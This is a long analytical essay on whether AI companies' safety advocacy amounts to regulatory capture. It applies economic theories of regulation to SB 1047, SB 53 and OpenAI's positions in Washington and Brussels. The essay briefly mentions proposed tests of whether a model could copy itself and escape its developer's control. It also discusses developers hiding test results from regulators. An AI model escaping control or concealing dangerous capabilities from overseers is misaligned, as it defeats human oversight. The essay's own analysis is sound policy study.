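# Does safety talk help companies capture their regulators? The AI debate and the evidence from social media trust and safety

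## Regulatory capture, trust and safety, and the three claims at issue

Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators away from the public interest and towards a private one. Companies that build advanced AI warn that their products could do great harm and ask governments for safety rules, which some critics call an attempt at capture. Social media companies faced a similar dispute some years earlier, when they asked for safety laws and critics accused the teams that enforced their safety policies of favouring one political side.

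In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture against an AI company. He wrote in a post that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

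Two months later, the State Department told its staff to reject visa applications from people who had worked on what the administration considers "censorship" of Americans' speech, including fact-checking and content moderation (Michigan Public, 2025). A White House spokesman later told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that nobody had been censored more in recent years than Donald Trump and his movement.

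### What counts as capture

The older explanation of regulation is that governments act in the public interest to correct market failures, such as a factory polluting a river without paying for the damage. Capture theory, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, holds that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit.

How often capture happens depends a good deal on the definition. Ernesto Dal Bó, in a 2006 review that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, described it as the process by which special interests affect "state intervention in any of its forms", which would take in almost any successful lobbying. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), ask for more: industry influence has to produce a policy that goes against the public interest. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the industry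 must have intended the result. On their standard, anyone who alleges capture should

- offer a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn,
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

That is a high bar, and they admit that it may cause some real capture to go undetected, but they think people far more often see capture where there is none. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which spared existing stations new competition, and the decision became a classic example of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker later examined the record and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. As Moss and Carpenter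 recount in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014), every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the refusal. People had inferred capture solely because the existing stations benefited.

Capture can add rules or weaken them. Entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler described, produces rules that burden rivals or newcomers more than the firms that asked for them. Weakening capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive", leaves rules absent, soft or unenforced. One of its tools is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised. Moss and Carpenter think weakening capture is now probably more common than entry-barrier capture, at least in the United States, because so much modern regulation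 concerns health, safety and the environment, where companies mostly want lower costs.

A captured rule may still be worth having. Moss and Carpenter treat a rule as desirable if its benefits minus its costs, *B* − *K*, are at least some threshold *η*. Capture is "strong" only if the loss it causes, *C*, brings the total below that threshold, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, and they suspect that such cases are rare. Capture justifies deregulation only when it is strong, though people who allege capture often go straight on to recommend deregulation. If capture has weakened a rule, the remedy may well be a tougher one.

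### How trust and safety works

Trust and safety is the industry's name for the teams and policies an online platform uses to decide which content and accounts to remove, label or demote. The work starts with a written policy. If a platform bans false statements about when or how to vote, for example, its policy staff have to decide whether the ban covers a joke about voting on Wednesday or a news report that repeats the false date. They then turn those decisions into instructions that thousands of reviewers can apply consistently.

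Then the platform has to find the posts. Users report some, and software finds many more by matching uploads against fingerprints of known material or by scoring each post for the likelihood that it breaks a rule. When the score is high enough, the software may act alone. Other cases go to human reviewers, often contractors, who pass the difficult ones to specialists. The platform can label the post, show it to fewer people, remove it, or suspend the account. Users can appeal for a second review, usually by the same company and occasionally by an outside body.

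Much trust and safety work concerns spam, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, which is one reason practitioners object to calling it "censorship". Alice Goguen Hunsberger, who has worked in trust and safety at OpenAI and the dating app Grindr, told NPR, in a report carried by BTPM (2025), that she was "alarmed" to see the work conflated with censorship. NYU Stern's *Trump's Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America's Adversaries* (2025) adds that moderators hold back propaganda from Russia, Iran and China.

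Still, a political preference could enter at any of these steps. The policy staff might define a harm so that it mostly covers one party's claims, or reviewers might penalize one politician for conduct they would excuse in another. Pressure can also come from outside through jawboning, in which the government informally presses a company to act against speech that the government may not lawfully ban itself. In *Missouri v. Biden*, Missouri and Louisiana accused federal agencies of jawboning.

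### What the laws ask for

Four laws set the terms for platforms:

- **Section 230** of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, and also for removing, in good faith, material they find objectionable. It permits moderation without requiring it.
- **Germany's NetzDG** (2017) made large platforms remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within a week, or risk fines of up to €50 million. EU law has since largely replaced it.
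- **The EU Digital Services Act** (2022) obliges platforms to act on reports of illegal content, to give users reasons for removals and to let them appeal. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, and submit to yearly audits.
- **The UK Online Safety Act** (2023) requires services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue.

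Safety rules for AI resemble the last two more than the first two, because they mostly regulate how a company manages risk rather than individual outputs. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which the laws identify by computing power, revenue or both. The usual starting point is a published safety framework. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes the core of these frameworks as "if-then commitments", under which a company will apply certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote such frameworks before any law required them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large developers to publish one and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

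Audits go further, because they add an outsider's judgement to the company's own. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The strongest power on the usual list is to block a model altogether. Politico, quoted in Merchant's (2026) *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, described a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 and that leaked in October. The bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

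### Three claims, and what would test them

People who say that a company uses safety to capture its regulator may mean any of three things.

**Safety rules shut out rivals.** Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens a small company more than a large one, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out. Suppose a safety framework, an audit and the staff to maintain them cost $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but 50% for a company with $10 million. Economists call the deliberate use of this effect "raising rivals' costs."

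The claim gains support if large companies ask for strict rules that also apply to small competitors, if they oppose exemptions for them, and if small firms then leave the market or stop entering it. It loses support if the large companies accept thresholds that exempt small firms. Market share alone is weak evidence because training a frontier model is expensive with or without a safety law. A fair test compares firms or countries covered by the law with similar ones that were not.

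**Safety talk replaces binding rules.** On this claim, companies use their own safety work to argue for light regulation. Yew and Judge say companies present tests of AI models as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to write into law. One of their examples is Anthropic, which responded to SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, by calling the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that safety work can protect people and hold off regulation at the same time.

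The idea is much older than AI. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the industry's new federal regulator, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision even though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, caution that it contains one man's prediction and does not show what the regulator later did.

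Evidence for this claim would be a company that praises regulation in general but fights specific bills, or that supports a mild federal law because it would override stricter state ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, interprets the SB 1047 episode as such evidence, writing that large parts of the tech industry fought even a narrow set of documentation and review requirements. Evidence against the claim would be a company's support for binding rules, with penalties, that require more than the company already does. The last condition matters because a law that only requires what a company already does burdens it very little.

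These two claims lead to opposite predictions. A company that wants to shut out rivals should seek strict rules that it can afford to follow and they cannot, while one that wants to avoid regulation should seek soft rules or none. If a critic counts strict and soft proposals equally as proof of capture, no proposal could contradict the critic's theory.

Anthropic has faced both charges. Sacks accused it of frightening states into too much regulation. A year later Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, attacked the leaked draft for offering too little, because evaluators could certify themselves, the government would need a court order to stop a model, and the bill would override state laws such as SB 53. Both accusations could be true, of different proposals or of different parts of one bill, but each needs its own evidence and a stated baseline.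 Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a stronger bill already before Congress. The draft would look stricter compared with existing federal law, which has no such statute.

Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" only to mean shutting out rivals. They also doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, since a company that would rather have no rules gains from discrediting the people who ask for them.

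**Safety categories serve a political side.** Under this claim, a party or movement benefits, and the company may gain nothing. Supporting the claim requires evidence of political selectivity, meaning that rules are written or enforced so as to treat one side worse for the same conduct. An unequal outcome (a difference in how often each side is sanctioned) is weaker evidence than it looks, because if one side's users break a rule twice as often, even-handed enforcement will sanction them twice as often.

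The useful comparison is between users who behaved alike but differed in their politics. If the gap in sanctions persists among them, the claim gains support, and if it disappears, enforcement was probably fair. But a platform can consistently enforce a slanted definition of misinformation, so a proper test also needs a measure of harm that people on both sides accept. Internal messages and court records can also help, because they may show why staff set the rules they did and who had asked them to.

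For all three claims, whether a company is sincere and whether it gains an advantage are separate questions. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has put money into Anthropic, answered Sacks by calling the company "one of the good guys". That may be so, but nobody can infer from it what a given rule would do to a startup. Executives can believe their warnings and still profit from the law they ask for, and a cynical company can ask for a law that the public needs. Definitions of capture differ on whether sincerity matters. If a company sincerely promotes a rule that turns out to harm the public, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because the intent is missing. Wei and colleagues could, because their definition requires only influence and a bad outcome. The outcome seems the better guide for a legislator deciding how to vote, because the rule will have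 the same effect on the public and on rivals whatever its sponsor believed.

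## What economic theory predicts

Economists have tried for half a century to predict the effects of regulation from the interests of the people involved. Most people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture borrow from this work, but they usually leave out the details, some of which weaken the accusation.

### Why a small industry can beat a large public

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as something that industries buy from politicians. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.) The purchase works roughly like this:

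1. A rule costs each member of the public a little and gives each company in the industry a lot.
2. Learning about the rule would cost an ordinary voter more than the rule does, so most voters never hear of it. The companies follow it closely.
3. The companies offer politicians votes and resources, such as campaign money, fundraising and jobs for party workers.
4. A politician who refuses makes a determined enemy, while one who agrees loses almost nobody.

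A rule can pass this way even if the public loses more than the industry gains. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He thought the industry preferred the quota because new refiners would have entered the market to share any cash. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines, had not admitted any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

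Stigler tested his theory on limits on truck weight, which every state had by the early 1930s. The limits had a respectable public purpose, since trucks damage roads, but trucks also competed with railroads, mostly over short distances. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail journey was long (so trucks threatened the railroads less), and where the roads were better. The last result is what we would expect if legislators cared about the roads, so his data fit a mixture of private and public motives.

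The details of a rule can reveal more than its stated purpose. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road whether or not it competes with a train, so road damage cannot explain the difference. An AI bill can be checked the same way, by looking for distinctions that the stated danger would not justify.

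Two of Stigler's findings fit badly with the idea that big companies simply use regulation to crush small ones. Small firms have votes and sympathy, so politics tends to favour them. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily consumption and the largest only 3.8%. An AI law that exempts startups is therefore quite compatible with his theory. He also found that states were less likely to license occupations whose customers were businesses, because businesses have reason to organize against higher prices. AI developers sell to many such customers. (His statistics on licensing were weak, as he admitted. More than half of the coefficients were not significant.)

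The theory also has trouble explaining how regulation starts. Sam Peltzman, who generalized it in the 1970s, makes this point in a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. Industries fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the health, safety and environmental rules of the 1970s. But once a regulator existed, the industry usually had a large say in what the regulator did. If AI follows this pattern, the companies' position on whether to have a law will be less informative than their role in writing the standards, definitions and guidance that follow.

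Organized interests do not always win, either. In 1971 Peltzman worked on a White House plan to deregulate trucking and railroads. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, killed it because truckers and their union had frightened his members. Four years later Ford was president, inflation was high, and the government was paying for a bankrupt railroad. He revived the plan, and within five years Congress had enacted all of it.

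### Why campaigners and profit-seekers back the same law

Bruce Yandle joined a White House economic council in 1976, expecting to teach regulators how to avoid wasteful rules. He found that many of them already knew the economics, and that some companies were afraid he would succeed. In 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, he explained this with the example that gave the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory its name. Baptists want the law to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want the same law because it closes their legal competitors for a day.

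The two groups in Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* can support the same law without conspiring or even meeting. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers profit from the law and can spend some of that money on politics. Regulators want to avoid mistakes, difficult enforcement and angry legislators, and a simple ban helps with all three. Yandle thought this was why regulators like uniform rules even when those rules waste money, such as a requirement that a petrochemical plant cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. Requiring an identical audit of every AI developer would appeal to regulators for the same reason, and it would burden small developers most.

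In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". That seems fair, since it describes how a coalition can form but gives no way to predict whether it will win. He ended the original article by noting that after perhaps a century of agitation, the saloons were usually open on Sundays. The theory also fits AI companies imperfectly. A bootlegger profits from the Sunday law because he ignores it, but a frontier developer would have to obey the safety law it asked for, so it needs some other way to benefit.

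### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a market with one dominant company and many small rivals. Anything that raises the rivals' production costs leads them to produce less, so the dominant company can raise its price, sell more, or both. Unlike the older strategy of selling at a loss until competitors go bankrupt, this doesn't require the dominant company to lose money first, and it is profitable even if every rival survives. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which might shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

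The strategy pays if the price the company can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, it is enough that

Δ*AC* < Δ*MC* ÷ [1 + *d* / ((1 − *σ*) × *s*)]

where Δ*AC* is the rise in the dominant company's average cost, Δ*MC* is the rise in its rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), *σ* is the dominant company's market share, and *d* and *s* measure how strongly customers' demand and rivals' supply respond to price. Suppose the company has half the market and *d* and *s* are both 1. The expression in square brackets is then 3, so a rule that adds $3 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by $1. The company gains if the rule adds less than $1 to its own costs. If it has 80% of the market, the price rises by only 50 cents, because the rivals were too small for their troubles to matter much.

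The condition concerns marginal costs, but much of the cost of AI safety rules is fixed. An annual audit costs about the same whether a company answers a thousand queries or a billion. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost gives rivals no immediate reason to produce less, so the price does not rise right away. The dominant company benefits only if the cost eventually drives some rivals out or deters others from entering.

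Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, extended the argument to regulation and found that a whole industry can gain from a rule that raises everyone's costs. If the rule makes the last units of output expensive to produce, all the companies cut back, the price goes up, and they get much of the benefit of a cartel. They also considered the extreme case in which rivals can lobby back and a rule's supporters must outbid its opponents. The rule that passes is then the one that maximizes the industry's total profit, so a company can't win a rule that hurts its rivals more than it helps itself. This limit doesn't protect companies that haven't been founded yet, because they can't bid.

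### A worked example

The earlier example was a safety law that costs every company $5 million a year. The table shows how the burden, as a share of revenue, changes if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Law covers everyone | Exemption below $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
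| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption spares the smallest company a cost that would probably put it out of business. Revenue thresholds, which some AI statutes use, therefore seriously weaken the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument.

Some burden remains, because the $600 million company still pays nearly 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the $10 billion one, and it may be the more serious competitor. The threshold also gives companies a reason to stop growing just below it or to split in two. A company with a 20% profit margin earns $100 million on revenue of $500 million, but once the law applies, it needs revenue of $525 million to earn the same amount after compliance costs. Investors may take this into account years before a company reaches the threshold.

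Developers of downloadable models face a different difficulty because some duties are impossible for them to perform. Once other people have copies of a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or switch it off. A rule that requires such monitoring may cost a company that sells access through its own servers very little, but effectively ban its rivals' downloadable models. If the law sets its threshold by computing power, it can also cover a developer that gives its model away and has hardly any revenue. An exemption based on revenue helps small developers, but not a large company that releases its models.

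Exempt companies may also pay indirectly, as customers. If a startup with $20 million in revenue spends $4 million on access to a large developer's model, and safety checks on each query raise the price by 1%, the startup pays $40,000 more. That is 0.2% of its revenue, far less than 25%.

### What the regulator does not know

Stigler and Yandle were rather vague about the regulator itself. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), treated it as an agent that Congress hires to learn what Congress can't observe about a company.

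In a simplified version of the problem, a company can do a necessary job for either $80 million or $100 million, and only the company knows which. Congress needs the job done, so it pays $100 million. If the true cost is $80 million, the company keeps the extra $20 million. Congress then appoints a regulator, who sometimes discovers the true cost. If that cost is $80 million, the company would spend up to $20 million to stop the regulator from reporting it. It could offer a bribe, but the prospect of a good job later might be enough.

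Congress can reward the regulator for reporting, or it can reduce the amount at stake, for example by reimbursing the company's actual costs so that a company with low costs gains less by hiding them. But the company then has less reason to keep its costs down. Laffont and Tirole also concluded that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping politicians poorly informed.

In AI the hidden fact is more likely to be a danger than a cost, but the same reasoning applies. A developer knows what its tests found and how hard it looked. If a bad result would delay a model and lose $200 million in sales, the developer could protect up to $200 million in sales by hiding that result from the regulator or by not running the test. This is a problem for people who want strong rules, because the power to block a model gives a regulator the most influence over safety but also gives the developer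 the most to gain from hiding what it knows. A regulator with that power therefore needs a source of information that the developer does not control.

Outside groups can provide some of it. A companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), considers a regulator who may side with the industry and lets advocacy groups challenge the regulator's proposed rule at a hearing. These groups can catch a captured regulator, whereas Yandle's Baptists helped the bootleggers without meaning to.

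### Whether AI safety advocates are the Baptists

Thomas Metcalf took up the risk that companies will capture AI safety regulation in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI & Society*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the case in Yandle's terms. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and does not accuse them of seeking capture. Its argument is that they play the Baptists anyway:

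- Advocates spread alarm about AI, which makes legislators think mainly about harms and controls.
- Leading developers face fierce competition. By R Street's figures, quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80% since 2023, and the technical lead has passed among five or six companies with another ten close behind.
- Those developers also know far more about AI than legislators do, so they can influence how a law defines the companies it covers.
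- The advocates' concerns give the developers respectable cover for rules that burden smaller competitors. Future competitors have no lobbyists to object.

The mechanism is plausible. Its strongest part is the point about definitions, because a definition can shift costs from one company to another without attracting much attention. But the article gives no example of an AI company that obtained such a rule. Fierce competition gives the developers a motive, but a motive alone does not establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The same figures also show that newcomers were still able to enter the market.

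A coalition of this kind can also produce a good rule. Salop and colleagues wrote that a regulation may raise both consumers' welfare and some producers' profits, and that there was little decisive evidence that profit-seeking alone explained safety and environmental laws. Lancieri and Zingales mention that Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs, but we can't tell from that motive whether the controls were worth having.

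Companies can also profit from having no rules. The bootleggers-and-Baptists story is about companies that ask for a law, but a company that defeats one avoids compliance costs and any delay to its products. Stigler's logic applies equally well here, because the companies have a great deal at stake, while each member of the public bears a small share of the risk and has little reason to study the bill. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about absent or weak AI regulation.

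Accusations of capture can also serve private interests. Opponents of a safety law have their own Baptists, people who sincerely distrust government or care about open research, and their own bootleggers, companies that would find the law expensive. R Street recommends that legislators leave much of the work to private governance by insurers, standards bodies and firms that rate safety, which would presumably please companies that dislike public rules. The proposal may still be right, but it needs its own evidence. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as a model, but they are a discouraging example. Issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, and many with top ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

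### How a rule on the wrong company can reduce safety

Much of this argument assumes that a safety rule at least makes products safer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a model in which it may not. A developer makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for some use, such as medical screening. The order of play is:

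1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, *β*₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level, *β*₁, and they sell the product.

In the simplest version, revenue grows in proportion to the product's safety, *β*₁, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally, in units where each receives *β*₁ and pays half the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at 1 unit. The product's safety is then 2, and each company earns 2 − ½ = 1.5.

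Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 1.8, which is lower than the product's current level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 whatever level it starts from. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must do all the work at a cost of 1.62, but it still makes a profit of 0.18. The developer gets 1.8 for no effort, which is better than 1.5, so it stops investing in safety.

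| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. A minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, and one somewhat above 2 works as intended. In a more detailed simulation with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that setting a minimum only for the specialists lowered safety in two of the three uses, and that adding a minimum for the developer removed the problem.

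In the last row of the table, each company pays for all of its own safety work but receives only half of the resulting revenue, so without a rule both do too little. A rule that binds both stops either from leaving the work to the other. Companies could therefore ask for regulation, profit from it and make the public safer.

The result assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that everyone obeys the law, neither of which is certain. The model also leaves out lobbying. Still, under the rule that backfires, the developer's profit rises from 1.5 to 1.8, while the specialist loses nearly all of its profit. A large developer may sincerely believe that legislators should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying models, but it would also have a financial reason to tell them so. Such a rule would combine entry-barrier capture with weakening capture, because it burdens the smaller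 companies downstream and leaves the developer's models unregulated.

### Telling sincere support from self-serving support

A company that fears its own technology and a company that wants to hurt its competitors may endorse the same bill, so an endorsement alone is weak evidence of motive. Salop and colleagues suggested first asking whether the rule could plausibly raise rivals' costs and increase the sponsor's profits. If it could not, one can reject the explanation that the sponsor wants to hurt its competitors. Even if it could, the motive remains uncertain, because a rule that serves the public may have the same effect.

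The next step is to look at which provisions the company supports when it has a choice.

| Provision | Company that wants the protection | Company that wants to burden rivals | Company that wants to avoid rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own duties | Backs duties that bind it more than others | Backs duties that it already meets and rivals do not | Backs duties that change nothing |
| Small firms | Accepts exemptions where the danger is low | Opposes exemptions | Cites small firms as a reason to have no law |
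| Enforcement | Accepts outside inspectors with real powers | Accepts strict enforcement of standards it helped to write | Prefers to certify itself |
| Point of regulation | Accepts duties on developers as well as users of models | Wants the heaviest duties on whichever firms compete with it | Wants duties on other companies only |

Each of these signs can be misleading. A company may accept heavy duties because they raise prices across the industry. It may support an exemption for startups because its real competitors are other large companies, or because the bill would fail without one. It may welcome an outside inspector because it expects to influence that inspector later. The profit motive is a weaker explanation when a company does all three at once, at some cost to itself.

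Companies may also support regulation because they want legal certainty, a motive that can look like either sincerity or capture. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, has argued that technology companies often seek regulation to reduce their legal risk, citing the patchwork of state privacy bills. An AI company might likewise support a federal law mainly to avoid fifty different state laws. A fairly direct test of this motive is whether the company would accept a federal law as strict as the strictest state law it would replace, as a company that only wants uniformity should.

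## What AI companies have asked for in the name of safety

### A licence in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted outside experts to audit the models, and he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

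A licensing requirement is one of the most direct barriers to entry a government can create. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers working at a smaller scale.

In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although some uses of it might be. High-risk systems carried the heaviest duties in the draft AI Act. OpenAI made this argument in a white paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, Time magazine reported in June 2023. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He took this back within days.

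Someone could honestly hold both positions, believing that future models will need a licence and that current ones do not. But this combination also costs the company least, because it would escape the European duties immediately and need the American licence only later, if ever.

The European request fits weakening capture fairly well. Like the rule that backfires in the model by Laufer and colleagues, it would have moved duties from the developer to the companies that adapt its models. The request succeeded only in part, because the final Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones.

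The licensing proposal looks more like entry-barrier capture, but OpenAI did not stick with it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. If he had wanted licences to keep rivals out, he should have wanted them more by 2025, when he had more rivals.

### The accusation arrives before the laws

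By the autumn of 2023, some well-known researchers were calling the warnings self-serving. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

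Ng and LeCun had interests of their own, since Ng ran a fund that started AI companies and LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its models. They were right that some safety duties are impossible to meet for a developer whose model anyone can download. But they were mostly objecting to laws that nobody had written yet, so their charge was a prediction about what companies would ask for.

J. D. Vance brought the argument into government. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he worried that if Congress regulated AI under pressure from the leading companies, the rules would help those companies and not consumers. In February 2025, as vice president, he told a summit in Paris that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom it would benefit.

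That question is sensible, but it applies equally to an incumbent that asks for no regulation. The administration later supported a federal bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Anthropic, which the administration would soon accuse of capture, repeatedly opposed the bill, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

### SB 1047

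In 2024 California's SB 1047 gave AI companies a specific bill to support or oppose. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill's sponsors were campaign groups, the "Baptists" who seek regulation on principle, but few companies acted as "bootleggers" by backing it for commercial gain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI, which had asked for a federal licensing agency fifteen months earlier, argued that rules of this kind should come from Congress.

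Entry-barrier capture can't easily explain this. The threshold spared startups, and the companies best able to afford compliance fought the bill. Developers of downloadable models had a fair complaint about the shutdown duty, and Wiener amended the bill so that the duty excluded copies outside the developer's control. OpenAI praised regulation in general but fought this bill, which fits the second claim much better.

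Anthropic's position is harder to classify. In July 2024 it asked the legislature to drop most enforcement that would come before any harm and to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, arguing that developers were still working out which precautions were best. A LessWrong critique, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, pointed out that the version Anthropic wanted to change would have let the attorney general sue to enforce any provision. If a developer promised to test a model for help with bioweapons and then skipped the test, the state could have sued under that version, but under Anthropic's approach it would mostly have had to wait until harm occurred.

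Wiener accepted several of the changes. In August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in September Newsom vetoed it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his own account of this in a long post on X in December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) printed in translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). He had concluded that all the large AI companies hated the bill and that a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them supported it or stayed neutral. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not count as large. He spent several weeks on a compromise, talking to the other companies about their objections, drafting alternative structures for the bill and writing most of Anthropic's letter of amendments. He also read public choice economics to see whether the regulatory capture argument held up, and decided that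 capture was real in some industries but that critics were applying it to AI in a way that made basically no sense.

The other companies still found the amended bill too strict. Amodei says one investor made a mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. He also says he called the governor to repeat the company's support.

This is an interested party's account, two years after the event. The amendments would also have reduced Anthropic's legal exposure, so we can't tell from the letter alone whether the company was rescuing the bill or protecting itself. Its later support is better evidence, because it could have stayed neutral without hurting itself, or joined the rest of the industry. The episode involved some weakening of the bill, but it is a poor example of weakening capture and not an example of entry-barrier capture.

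### SB 53 and the dispute of October 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less: published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It gave this as a reason to support the bill, but this also makes its endorsement weak evidence that it was giving anything up. The law did add penalties, and it stopped companies from quietly dropping their promises. According to Amodei's December post, Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft that fed into the bill, but the bill's authors had to compromise until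 at least one other large company was neutral.

The resulting law also placed little burden on rivals, and a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted a more expensive one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, notes that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. Bullock (2026) adds in *Congress Should Do Something* that California has no realistic way to make the company disclose more.

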